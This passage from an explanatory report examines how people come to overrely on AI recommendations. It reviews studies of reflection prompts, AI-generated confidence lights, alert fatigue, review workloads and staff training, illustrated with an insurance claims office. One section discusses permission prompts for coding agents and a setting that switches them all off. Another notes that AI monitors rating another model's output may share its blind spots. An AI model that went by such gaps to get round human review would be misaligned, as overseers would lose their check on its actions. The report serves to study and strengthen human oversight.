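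A likely explanation is that the model's outcome was coded backwards, so the percentages are error rates. The order is exactly reversed, and so is the effect of planted errors. People were less accurate on the plans with planted errors in the unadjusted data, but more accurate on them in the model. If this guess is correct, the model favours the assumptions prompt over no prompt. Even so, when Ghosh and colleagues compared those two groups directly and corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33). Unless they resolve the contradiction, their study is not reliable evidence that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

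Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which prompts reduced overreliance. They rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, although the combination had no detectable effect on overreliance. According to the abstract, users found the what-if prompt more helpful, but its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the assumptions prompt. Fischer and colleagues mention a similar mismatch in a study of physicians, where showing them evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve their accuracy but made them more confident in their final decisions. An office that chooses a prompt by asking its staff which helps most could easily end up with the longest one, even if it doesn't reduce overreliance.

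If the gap between the assumptions and what-if prompts is real, the claims office example suggests a reason. Suppose the software's plan for paying for a storm-damaged roof has three steps: take the €2,000 repair bill, deduct 40% for the roof's age, and pay the rest. A what-if prompt asks what would happen without the deduction. The officer can correctly answer that the payment would rise by €800 without knowing whether the deduction is right. An assumptions prompt asks what the software assumed when it deducted 40%. It assumed that the roof was old, and she can check the roof's age in the surveyor's report.

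Ghosh and colleagues saw something similar in interviews with 12 other people. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. When prompted about assumptions, the participant went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that was not in the source document. But the interviews don't clearly show that one prompt is better, because people often returned to the source documents while answering what-if questions too.

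The two prompts also differed in how specific they were. A language model wrote the assumptions questions for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions came from a template. Participants may therefore have done better with the assumptions prompt because it was about the plan in front of them, rather than because assumptions are a better subject than consequences. An experiment with tailored questions for both would settle this.

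### Pointing to the doubtful cases

A system can tell people which recommendations deserve a closer look instead of asking them a question. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in the use of AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations.

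The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw two cues. The first was a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, giving its accuracy on standard medical test cases. The second gave a numerical accuracy rating for the case at hand, together with a red, orange or green light.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or quite large. The reviewers who did the scoring didn't know which group each physician was in. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, physicians earned up to 18 points per case for naming the most likely diagnosis, and single points for other items, such as each finding that supported or opposed it. A higher score therefore mostly means better final diagnoses, which is what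 patients would care about.

This is the most encouraging result so far for any kind of prompt, but the treatment group got both cues, so it is unclear whether the light helped or whether the reminder of ChatGPT's fallibility would have been enough. The score also averages all six cases. If the cues made no difference when the recommendation was right, the gain on the three wrong ones was about 15 points. If they made physicians doubt correct recommendations, that gain was larger but partly offset by losses on the other three cases. Such losses would matter more in an office where 19 recommendations in 20 are right than in the trial, where only half were.

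### When the light is wrong

According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for the trial, three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical test cases, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. A standard warning stays on the screen even when the light is green.

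The light is therefore the output of another AI system, and people can follow it as uncritically as they follow the recommendation. A red light on a correct recommendation wastes a physician's time and may lead her to abandon the right diagnosis, but a green light on a wrong one is probably more dangerous. When the breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked, the missing mark probably worked much like a green light.

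The Lahore team seems to have considered this danger when it made the green light so hard to get. But if most recommendations get an orange light, including most of the correct ones, people may start to assume that an orange recommendation is fine.

The three models may also miss the same errors. One of them, GPT-5.1, is the model behind the advice it rates. This may not have mattered much in the trial, because the researchers planted the errors, but in ordinary use the errors would be ChatGPT's own. A model that confidently recommends the wrong diagnosis may be just as confident when it rates that diagnosis, and other models that learned from similar material may agree. The light is likely to do worse on natural errors than on planted ones, but we can't tell from the trial how much worse.

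Averaging can also hide a warning. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test cases is 85%, and the three models rate a recommendation at 98%, 97% and 61%. The average is just over 85%, so the light is orange, even though one rating is far lower. A light based on the lowest rating would be red, but it would also turn red more often on correct recommendations.

Suppose the light in the claims office is imperfect, and turns red on 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 right ones. Officers would then have 135 red files a day, fewer than a third of them containing an error. If they read those files carefully and accepted everything else, they could catch at most 40 errors, and the other ten would almost certainly go unnoticed. Officers who used to catch 40 errors by reading every file would read far less but catch no more, while those who used to catch only ten could catch up to four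 times as many. The value of the light therefore depends on how well people were checking before it was introduced.

The Lahore team planned to compare results by the colour of the light, which would begin to show how physicians performed when the light misled them. The trial's abstract gives only the overall difference.

An officer who sees only a red light has no way of telling whether it is right. The office could make a wrong light easier to spot by having the system give the reason for its colour, such as "Red: the invoice and the photographs show different models of boiler." The officer can check this in a minute and disregard the light if the models match.

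### Asking for a fact from the file

Take a claim for a burst pipe, on which the software proposes to pay €1,150. The weak prompt is:

> Have you checked this?

A better one is:

> On what date did the pipe burst, and which document gives that date?

To answer, the officer has to open the plumber's report. Suppose it dates the leak to 10 May, and the policy began on 12 May. The software raised no flag, so the weak prompt gave her no particular reason to look at either date. With the better prompt, she enters the date of the leak, which shows that the policy didn't cover it. The screen can then show the policy's start date next to her answer, so she doesn't have to remember it.

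If the new question works, it is because she can't answer it with "yes" and because her answer bears directly on whether to pay. Asking for the document matters too, because otherwise she could copy the date from the software's summary, which may contain the mistake. A supervisor who doubts that she opened the file can compare her answer with the report.

None of the studies described here compared a question like this with "Have you checked this?", so the case for it rests on reasoning rather than a trial. Its obvious weakness is that it draws attention only to dates. If the software had misread the amount on the bill, an officer could answer correctly and still approve the wrong payment. The office should therefore ask about a fact its software tends to get wrong. For flood claims, where the software does worst, the question might be "How high did the water reach in the photographs?"

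Some decisions depend on more than one fact. If the software recommends refusing a claim as fraudulent, a single date or measurement usually won't settle whether the recommendation is right. The prompt could instead ask the officer to name the item in the file that best supports the refusal and the item that counts most against it. She could still answer carelessly, but she would have to name something in the file.

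## When to interrupt, and how often

A claims officer who has to enter the date a pipe burst will probably open the plumber's report the first time. By the two-hundredth claim, she knows that the date in the software's summary is nearly always right and that she can copy it from there. She now answers without thinking, even though the question is as good as it was on the first day.

*Habituation* means that people respond less to a prompt or warning after seeing it repeatedly. It limits how often an office can ask a question and still get a considered answer.

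### How a question turns into a click

Some of the most direct measurements come from security warnings, such as the message that asks whether an app may use your contacts. In a three-week field experiment reported in *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), people heeded such warnings far less at the end than at the start. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, adherence fell much more slowly and was still high after three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20 percent advantage for the changing warnings. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues) describes a five-day experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, in which attention dropped sharply over the working week and recovered only partly between days.

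An office could apply the idea by varying the colour and layout of its prompts. This would make the officer look at the question, but she could still answer it by copying the date from the summary. Three weeks is also short compared with the time people usually spend in a job.

Hospitals have much longer experience with interruptions. For example, their software warns a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact, and the doctor can override the warning. Clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts, according to figures cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). A doctor's reflex to dismiss the software's warning, like a claims officer's reflex to accept its recommendation, is the quickest way back to work.

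A high override rate doesn't prove that people ignored the alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27%). In three out of five overrides, then, the physician said they would follow the advice. They may have done so, in which case the alert worked, or they may have chosen whichever reason would close the window.

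Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One is that clinicians respond less to any alert the more often they see it. The other is that clinicians who receive too many alerts, most of them uninformative, can't pick out the useful ones. The researchers used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year about things like overdue vaccines and accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians also typically received nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none.

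The results favoured the second explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. If familiarity were the cause, acceptance of six newly introduced reminders should have declined over time, but it didn't.

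That last result is weaker than it looks, because clinicians who already dismissed four in five reminders may have treated the new ones the same way from the first day. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both explanations are probably partly right, but an office can more easily apply the finding on repeats. If an officer has already confirmed the date of the leak, the system shouldn't prompt her to confirm it again when she reopens the file.

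*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the correct ones. A prompt on every claim would have the same problem, since 950 of the 1,000 daily files have no error to find.

Approval rates for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, show a similar pattern. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally asked the developer for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task.

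The 97% alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless, and even perfect reviewers in the claims office would accept 95% of recommendations. The contrast with plans is more suggestive. People see fewer plans, and they can form an opinion about a plan more easily than about a single command. But they may also reject plans as a matter of taste, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions another response to too many prompts, a setting that turns them all off.

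### Reflection takes time that AI was meant to save

Even a reviewer who wants to think about each item may not have time, because AI speeds up the production of work that someone still has to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. By April 2026, the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

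The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

The number of commented reviews rose even as their percentage fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 by the end, and commented reviews rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the rest without it.

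It's not clear that the code suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, perhaps because automated reviewers made up for the missing human ones, or because some reviewers read the code carefully before approving it without comment. But reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects, and the researchers claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so other firms may see less growth and less strain. But its target was based on the number of merged pull requests, which kept rising while human review declined.

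de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, argues that this conflict is built in. Organisations adopt AI to make decisions faster, and a reflection step slows people down at the very moment when the AI has an answer ready. A laboratory study can accommodate the extra minutes, but a workplace that measures quantity or speed leaves little room for them. If a rival tool offers the same AI without the friction, organisations will also feel pressure to switch to it.

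This argument offers no new data, but the software company fits its first part well. The part about competition depends on whom errors harm. An insurer that overpays loses its own money, so it has a reason to buy the slower tool if that tool catches more overpayments. A wrong refusal mainly harms the policyholder, so the insurer has less reason to resist the pressure towards speed.

Offices often introduce prompts without deciding where the time will come from. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, a primary care doctor estimated that each alert took two to three minutes and that 60 to 70 arrived each day. That adds up to 2 to 3.5 hours a day, and the doctor's schedule allowed no time for it. Some colleagues came in at weekends to catch up.

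Suppose 20 claims officers share the 1,000 files, 50 each. A one-minute prompt on every file takes 50 minutes of each officer's day. If managers still expect 50 files, the easiest way for an officer to make up the time is to rush through the prompts. An office that wants officers to take the prompts seriously has to lower the target or ask less often.

### Choosing which files to interrupt

Asking less often requires a rule for when to ask. The table gives five possible triggers, with invented thresholds.

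| Trigger | Example in the claims office | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Any claim for more than €5,000 | Small errors that recur, such as paying €80 too little for every bicycle |
| Irreversibility | Any payment that the office couldn't get back | Wrong refusals that the policyholder could appeal against but doesn't |
| Model uncertainty | Any recommendation to which the software gives less than 80% confidence | Errors that the software makes confidently |
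| Disagreement with an independent estimate | Any payment more than 30% away from the usual cost of such a repair | Errors that both estimates share, and unusual claims that happen to look normal |
| Random sampling | One file in 20, chosen by lot | 19 errors in 20 |

A rule based on stakes has to use the amount the policyholder claims. If it used the amount the software recommends paying, it would miss every wrong refusal, because the recommended payment for a refusal is zero.

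Model uncertainty is easy to use if the software already produces a confidence score, but it has the same weakness as the traffic light in the physicians' trial, which could turn green on a wrong diagnosis. Disagreement with another estimate can catch some errors that the model makes with high confidence, if the other estimate is independent. If both systems take the repair cost from the same badly scanned invoice, they will agree on the wrong figure. An officer's own figure, entered before she sees the recommendation, is more independent, but the office saves no time because she has to assess every claim herself.

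Random sampling is a poor way to catch errors. Fifty files a day would contain two or three of them. Its value is that it doesn't depend on anyone's theory about where the errors are. Over 20 working days, the sample would contain about 50 errors, and if most of them had set off none of the other triggers, the office would know that its rules were looking in the wrong place. (It could also hide seeded errors, known wrong recommendations, among the files.)

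It makes sense to multiply the probability of an error by its cost. A €10,000 claim with a 2% chance of being completely wrong has an expected loss of €200, compared with €150 for a €500 claim with a 30% chance. The two deserve about the same attention, but a rule based only on stakes would miss the small claim, and one based only on uncertainty would miss the large one.

There is some hospital evidence on sorting alerts by severity. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often alerts at three levels stopped a prescription:

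| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts but accounted for only about 1% of the stopped prescriptions, so the hospital could have dropped them all and lost very little. The figures don't show that sorting made doctors more attentive to the serious alerts, because those alerts also concerned worse prescriptions and were presumably harder to bypass. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, offers modest support for tiered alerts, reporting that they have proved feasible in single-site studies.

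The hospital's results also show that the threshold for interrupting doctors affects which prescriptions go through. Prescriptions for a condition that the drug wasn't meant to treat were more likely to go through because the hospital had downgraded those alerts to reminders. The study still recommends reminders for such low-risk categories, to spare doctors the interruption. If doctors disregard 99% of reminders, it would be more honest to switch them off and acknowledge that nobody is checking these prescriptions.

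The timing of an interruption within a task also matters. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians typically said that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One explained that they had opened the chart with a specific goal, and the subject of the alert was not a priority just then. A claims officer who opens a file to look up a phone number will likewise dismiss a question about water damage. The question should appear when she is about to settle the claim.

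### When disagreeing takes longer than agreeing

Many systems ask for a reason only when someone departs from the recommendation. Suppose an officer can accept a recommended €400 with one click, but must spend three minutes writing a paragraph if she wants to pay €900. If she is fairly sure that €400 is too low, she may write it. If she only has a suspicion, she will probably accept the €400 to save time. The writing requirement thus sets a minimum strength for the doubts she acts on, though nobody decided what that minimum should be. Ms. Beebe's hospital set a higher barrier by requiring a physician's approval to override the sepsis alert.

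Employers have decent reasons to ask workers to explain overrides. Written explanations can show where the software goes wrong, and having to give one may deter careless overrides. But workers can also accept recommendations carelessly, and the system doesn't require an explanation for acceptances.

A small amount of friction doesn't stop people who plan to do something else. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors had to select a reason from a list to override it, and they still overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts, most often saying they would measure the blood pressure again. Selecting a reason takes only a few seconds, so this is little evidence of what would happen if doctors had to write a paragraph.

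The simplest remedy is to ask the officer the same question whichever way she decides, such as "Which document best supports the amount you are about to pay?" If that takes too long on 1,000 files, the office can ask it only on the files that a trigger selects. The office can also replace the paragraph with a short list of reasons and an optional comment.

### A prompt that worked for 18 months

Adding more friction to one choice than another can be useful when an organisation knows which way people tend to err. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) says that roughly half of the antibiotics American doctors prescribe for acute respiratory infections go to patients whose infections the drugs won't improve. Education and published guidelines had done little to change this.

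Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested three remedies in an 18-month randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. One required clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic to write a justification in the patient's electronic record, where colleagues could see it. Another suggested alternative treatments, and the third was an email that compared each clinician's inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers. Each practice received zero to three remedies, and every clinician received education on the guidelines.

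The justifications and the emails both reduced inappropriate prescribing. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the rates from the end of the trial and from a year later:

| Remedy | Inappropriate prescribing when it stopped | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
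| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Many practices had more than one remedy, so the gap between 14.2% and 6.1% is not the effect of justifications alone. Still, this is much better evidence than most experiments on prompts provide, because it comes from real patients in ordinary clinics over a year and a half. Clinicians may have grown used to the prompt in that time, but not enough to make it useless.

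The prompt lost most of its benefit after it was removed. A year later, the justification group no longer differed from the controls, but the peer-comparison group still did. The researchers suggest that the peer-comparison emails made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image, while the justifications depended on the prompt. De Jong similarly worries that people who reflect only when an AI system prompts them may not learn to do it unprompted. An office that introduces a good prompt will probably need to keep it to maintain the benefit.

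The trial doesn't explain why this prompt kept working when clinicians click past so many others. One likely reason is that clinicians could avoid writing a justification by not prescribing the antibiotic, which was usually the right decision anyway. Another is that colleagues could read the justification, and a reason like "patient wants it" would be embarrassing to leave in a medical record.

The first of those reasons doesn't carry over to the claims office. The trial's prompt targeted a known bad habit, but nobody knows in advance which of the software's recommendations are wrong. If officers had to justify every refusal, they would refuse fewer valid claims and pay more fraudulent ones. The trial also included only clinicians who volunteered. In a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, antibiotic prescribing for infections that don't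 warrant it fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but none of the three interventions was significantly associated with the fall. Without a comparison group, an office would have credited its new prompt with the whole improvement.

### Everyone briefly, or a few properly

The claims office can now compare putting a one-minute prompt on all 1,000 files with putting a four-minute prompt on 150 files selected by triggers. Suppose the 150 files contain 35 of the day's 50 errors, and that officers who see a prompt on every file grow used to it and catch 40% of errors. Officers who see a prompt only occasionally catch 60% of errors on the prompted files and 30% on the others. All of these rates are invented.

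| | One minute on all 1,000 files | Four minutes on 150 files |
|---|---|---|
| Time per day | 16 h 40 min | 10 h |
| Errors caught on prompted files | 40% of 50 = 20 | 60% of 35 = 21 |
| Errors caught on other files | none left | 30% of 15 = 4.5 |
| Total caught | 20 | 25.5 |

Officers catch more errors in less time with the targeted prompt. The difference is larger if you count only the additional errors they catch because of the prompts. Without prompts, officers would catch 30% of the 50 errors, or 15. With the universal prompt they would catch five more, at three hours and 20 minutes each, and with the targeted prompt they would catch 10.5 more, at about 57 minutes each.

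If each prompt also led officers to reject one in 50 correct recommendations, they would wrongly reject 19 a day with the universal prompt and about two with the targeted one. The universal prompt would then do more harm than good, since it helps officers catch only five more errors.

Whether targeting is better depends on how well the triggers pick out files with errors. With the same detection rates, the selected files must contain at least 17 of the 50 errors for the targeted prompt to catch more than the universal one. A random selection of 150 files would contain seven or eight. It matters less whether officers relax on the other 850 files. Even if they accepted all of those unread, they would still catch 21 errors, one more than with the universal prompt. But officers can get used to the targeted prompt too, although each of them sees only seven or eight a day. If their detection rate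 on the selected files fell below about 44%, the universal prompt would catch more errors.

Targeting also loses if the universal prompt keeps detection above 51%, because 51% of the 50 daily errors is 25.5. Detection may well stay above that level at first, while the question is new. If officers caught 60% in the first week, they would find 30 errors a day with the universal prompt. An office that ran a one-week pilot would then adopt it, because the pilot would end before detection fell to 40%.

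## Training staff to question outputs and colleagues

A prompt can direct an officer to the right file, but she still has to know how to examine the recommendation. If she finds that it is wrong and her supervisor wants the file closed, she also has to disagree with someone who has more authority. These skills are separate, since an officer may be good at spotting bad refusals but never mention them, and one who argues about everything may mostly be challenging recommendations that are right.

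### What 20 hours of training didn't prevent

The physicians who saw the traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken an AI course beforehand. The same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, shows how physicians with this kind of training respond to wrong advice without the light.

The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors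 in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

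Wrong advice still did harm after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training reduced that harm, because every participant had taken the course. Given the same flawed advice, untrained physicians might have scored 60%, which would mean the course helped a lot, or 73%, which would mean it didn't help.

Part of the gap also comes from missing help rather than automation bias. A physician who rejected all three wrong recommendations still had to find those diagnoses herself, while physicians in the other group had the right answers available. The trial can't separate the two effects, but the effect of missing help is probably small, given that access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only two points in the 2024 trial mentioned earlier.

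The traffic-light trial had no untrained group either, and *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation because all 60 physicians in that trial had received AI training. According to the paper's abstract, nobody knew whether such training improves diagnostic reasoning.

### Practising on failures

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of older research, says that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That may be too pessimistic about training in which people experience the system's failures instead of just hearing about them.

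*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 23 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students had learned to find faults by hand, and the researchers warned them all that the aid might fail. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for about half the students. For the rest, it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected faults.

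Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to react in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in practice. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the second had learned in practice, but in a claims office that failure would harm a policyholder.

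The practice didn't help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't look any harder for problems while the aid was silent.

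This suggests that practising on wrong payment amounts will make officers check amounts, but may not help them catch fraud that the software fails to flag. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover each of the system's functions and the ways it can fail. Their experiment was very small, though, and it tested participants straight after the practice, so it can't show whether the effect would last a week.

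### Trained against untrained

An employer who wants to know whether a course works needs to compare people who took it with people who didn't. The closest recent comparisons come from schools, and their results conflict.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 final-year Estonian school pupils to read one of two texts. One took about four minutes to read and explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other was a one-minute introduction. The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT recommendation. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

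| | Introduction only | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected a right recommendation | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in overreliance could be due to chance, but the rise in underreliance was statistically significant. Overall, pupils who read the longer text made the wrong choice about whether to follow ChatGPT 43% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the others. The result would be far worse in an office where 19 in 20 recommendations are right. At the same rates, officers would reject about four more wrong recommendations a day, but also 168 more right ones. These numbers come from teenagers doing puzzles, so they aren't a reliable forecast for claims officers, but a course that only makes people more suspicious could easily cause more errors than it prevents.

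Pupils who rejected a wrong recommendation usually still didn't find the right answer. Across both groups, they rejected 69 of 144 wrong recommendations but solved the puzzle correctly in only 22 of those 69 cases.

The experiment had so few pupils that it could have missed a modest benefit, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce overreliance. The pupils also received very little training, only four minutes of reading.

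A longer and more practical course had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. There they learned why a chatbot's fluent answers can be wrong, then practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, judging the answer, and revising the question. The practice tasks were unrelated to the later test.

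Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of these left out information that the chatbot needed. When pupils used one of the poor questions, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

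Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, for instance in science ability. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The trained pupils were not significantly better at telling good suggested questions from poor ones. The workshop may have made them more willing to act on their doubts without making those doubts more accurate, which would still be useful.

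Their study also suggests that an employer could misjudge its training by relying on staff surveys. Pupils' own ratings of their attitudes to AI, their trust in it and their understanding of it did not reliably predict what they did with the chatbot. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training reported higher AI literacy than a control group, scoring 55.2 against 51.4. A company that got the same result from a staff survey wouldn't know whether its staff had become better at catching errors.

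### Teaching where the software fails

Officers might benefit more from learning where their own software goes wrong than from a general course on AI. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which failure patterns are worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct outputs in the group

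In the claims office, 30 of the software's 50 daily errors fall among the 100 flood claims. Flood claims have a coverage of 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, and an error ratio of 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, which means one output in three is wrong, but they say a lower ratio may be enough where mistakes are serious. A warning about the other 900 claims, which have an error ratio of about 0.02, would be nearly useless because it would be wrong 44 times for each time it was right.

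The researchers also tested whether people can use such lessons. They recruited 20 people, mainly doctoral students in their own field and their friends, and taught them descriptions of an older model's strengths and weaknesses. Before and after the teaching, participants said whether they would use the model for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen participants became better at predicting where it would fail.

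The lessons made participants worse at predicting failures on some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. An officer who has learned that the software is bad at "water damage" could likewise start to distrust it on burst pipes, where it may be fine.

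An earlier study taught people the same descriptions and found that they answered no more accurately with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can know the model is about to fail and still be unable to solve the problem alone. Officers who are told about flood claims therefore also have to know how to assess a flood.

### A routine for one recommendation

Telling an officer to "be critical" gives her nothing to do. A short routine does, and the following one takes a few minutes, so it suits the files that a trigger has selected:

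1. Form your own estimate before you look at the recommendation.
2. Name the fact that would reverse the decision.
3. Check that fact in one source other than the software's summary.
4. Compare the case with a similar one that a person assessed.

Suppose a policyholder claims for hail damage to a car. The officer looks at the photographs, sees about a dozen dents in the bonnet, and guesses €1,500. The software recommends €2,800. She asks herself what would justify €2,800 and decides that only roof damage would. The garage's inspection sheet lists damage only to the bonnet, and a colleague settled a claim for similar dents to the same model, from the same storm, for €1,450. She overrides the recommendation. If the inspection sheet had listed a dented roof, she would have accepted the €2,800, and the routine would have worked just as well.

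The third step is useful only if the officer does the second step well. Checking one document is quick, but she could spend the time confirming the car's registration number, which has no bearing on the amount. If she names the decisive fact first, she knows which document to open and commits to changing her mind if that document contradicts the recommendation. In the spacecraft experiment, about a fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had first looked up every reading that proved the diagnosis wrong.

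Most of the others hadn't checked enough. Students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. This is a correlation, and careful students may just be better students, but it is some reason to favour checking over general wariness.

If the office settled the earlier claim by accepting the software's figure, the comparison in the last step shows only that the software is consistent, not that it is correct.

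Nobody has tested this routine as a whole. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends similar habits for clinicians, including an independent first assessment and a structured search for contradictions, but doesn't test them either. The evidence for the first step alone is mixed, since answering first made almost no difference to accuracy in the experiments with skin photographs.

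### Telling someone senior

An officer who has found the error may object and be told to proceed anyway, as Adam Hart was after he discovered the dialysis catheter. Aviation and medicine have scripts for what to say next.

CUS is a script for raising concerns, named after three phrases of increasing strength: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". Teams trained in it know that the third phrase means stop. AHRQ teaches hospital staff both CUS and the two-challenge rule, which comes from aviation. Under that rule, someone whose concern gets no adequate answer must raise it a second time. If that fails too, they take stronger action, which can mean going to a more senior person or, in a cockpit, taking the controls.

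In the claims office, the software recommends refusing a €6,200 claim for a leak because the policy doesn't cover gradual damage. The officer's supervisor wants her to approve the refusal before the day's letters go out at noon.

"I'm concerned about this one," she says. "The software calls the leak gradual, but the plumber's report says a joint failed overnight."

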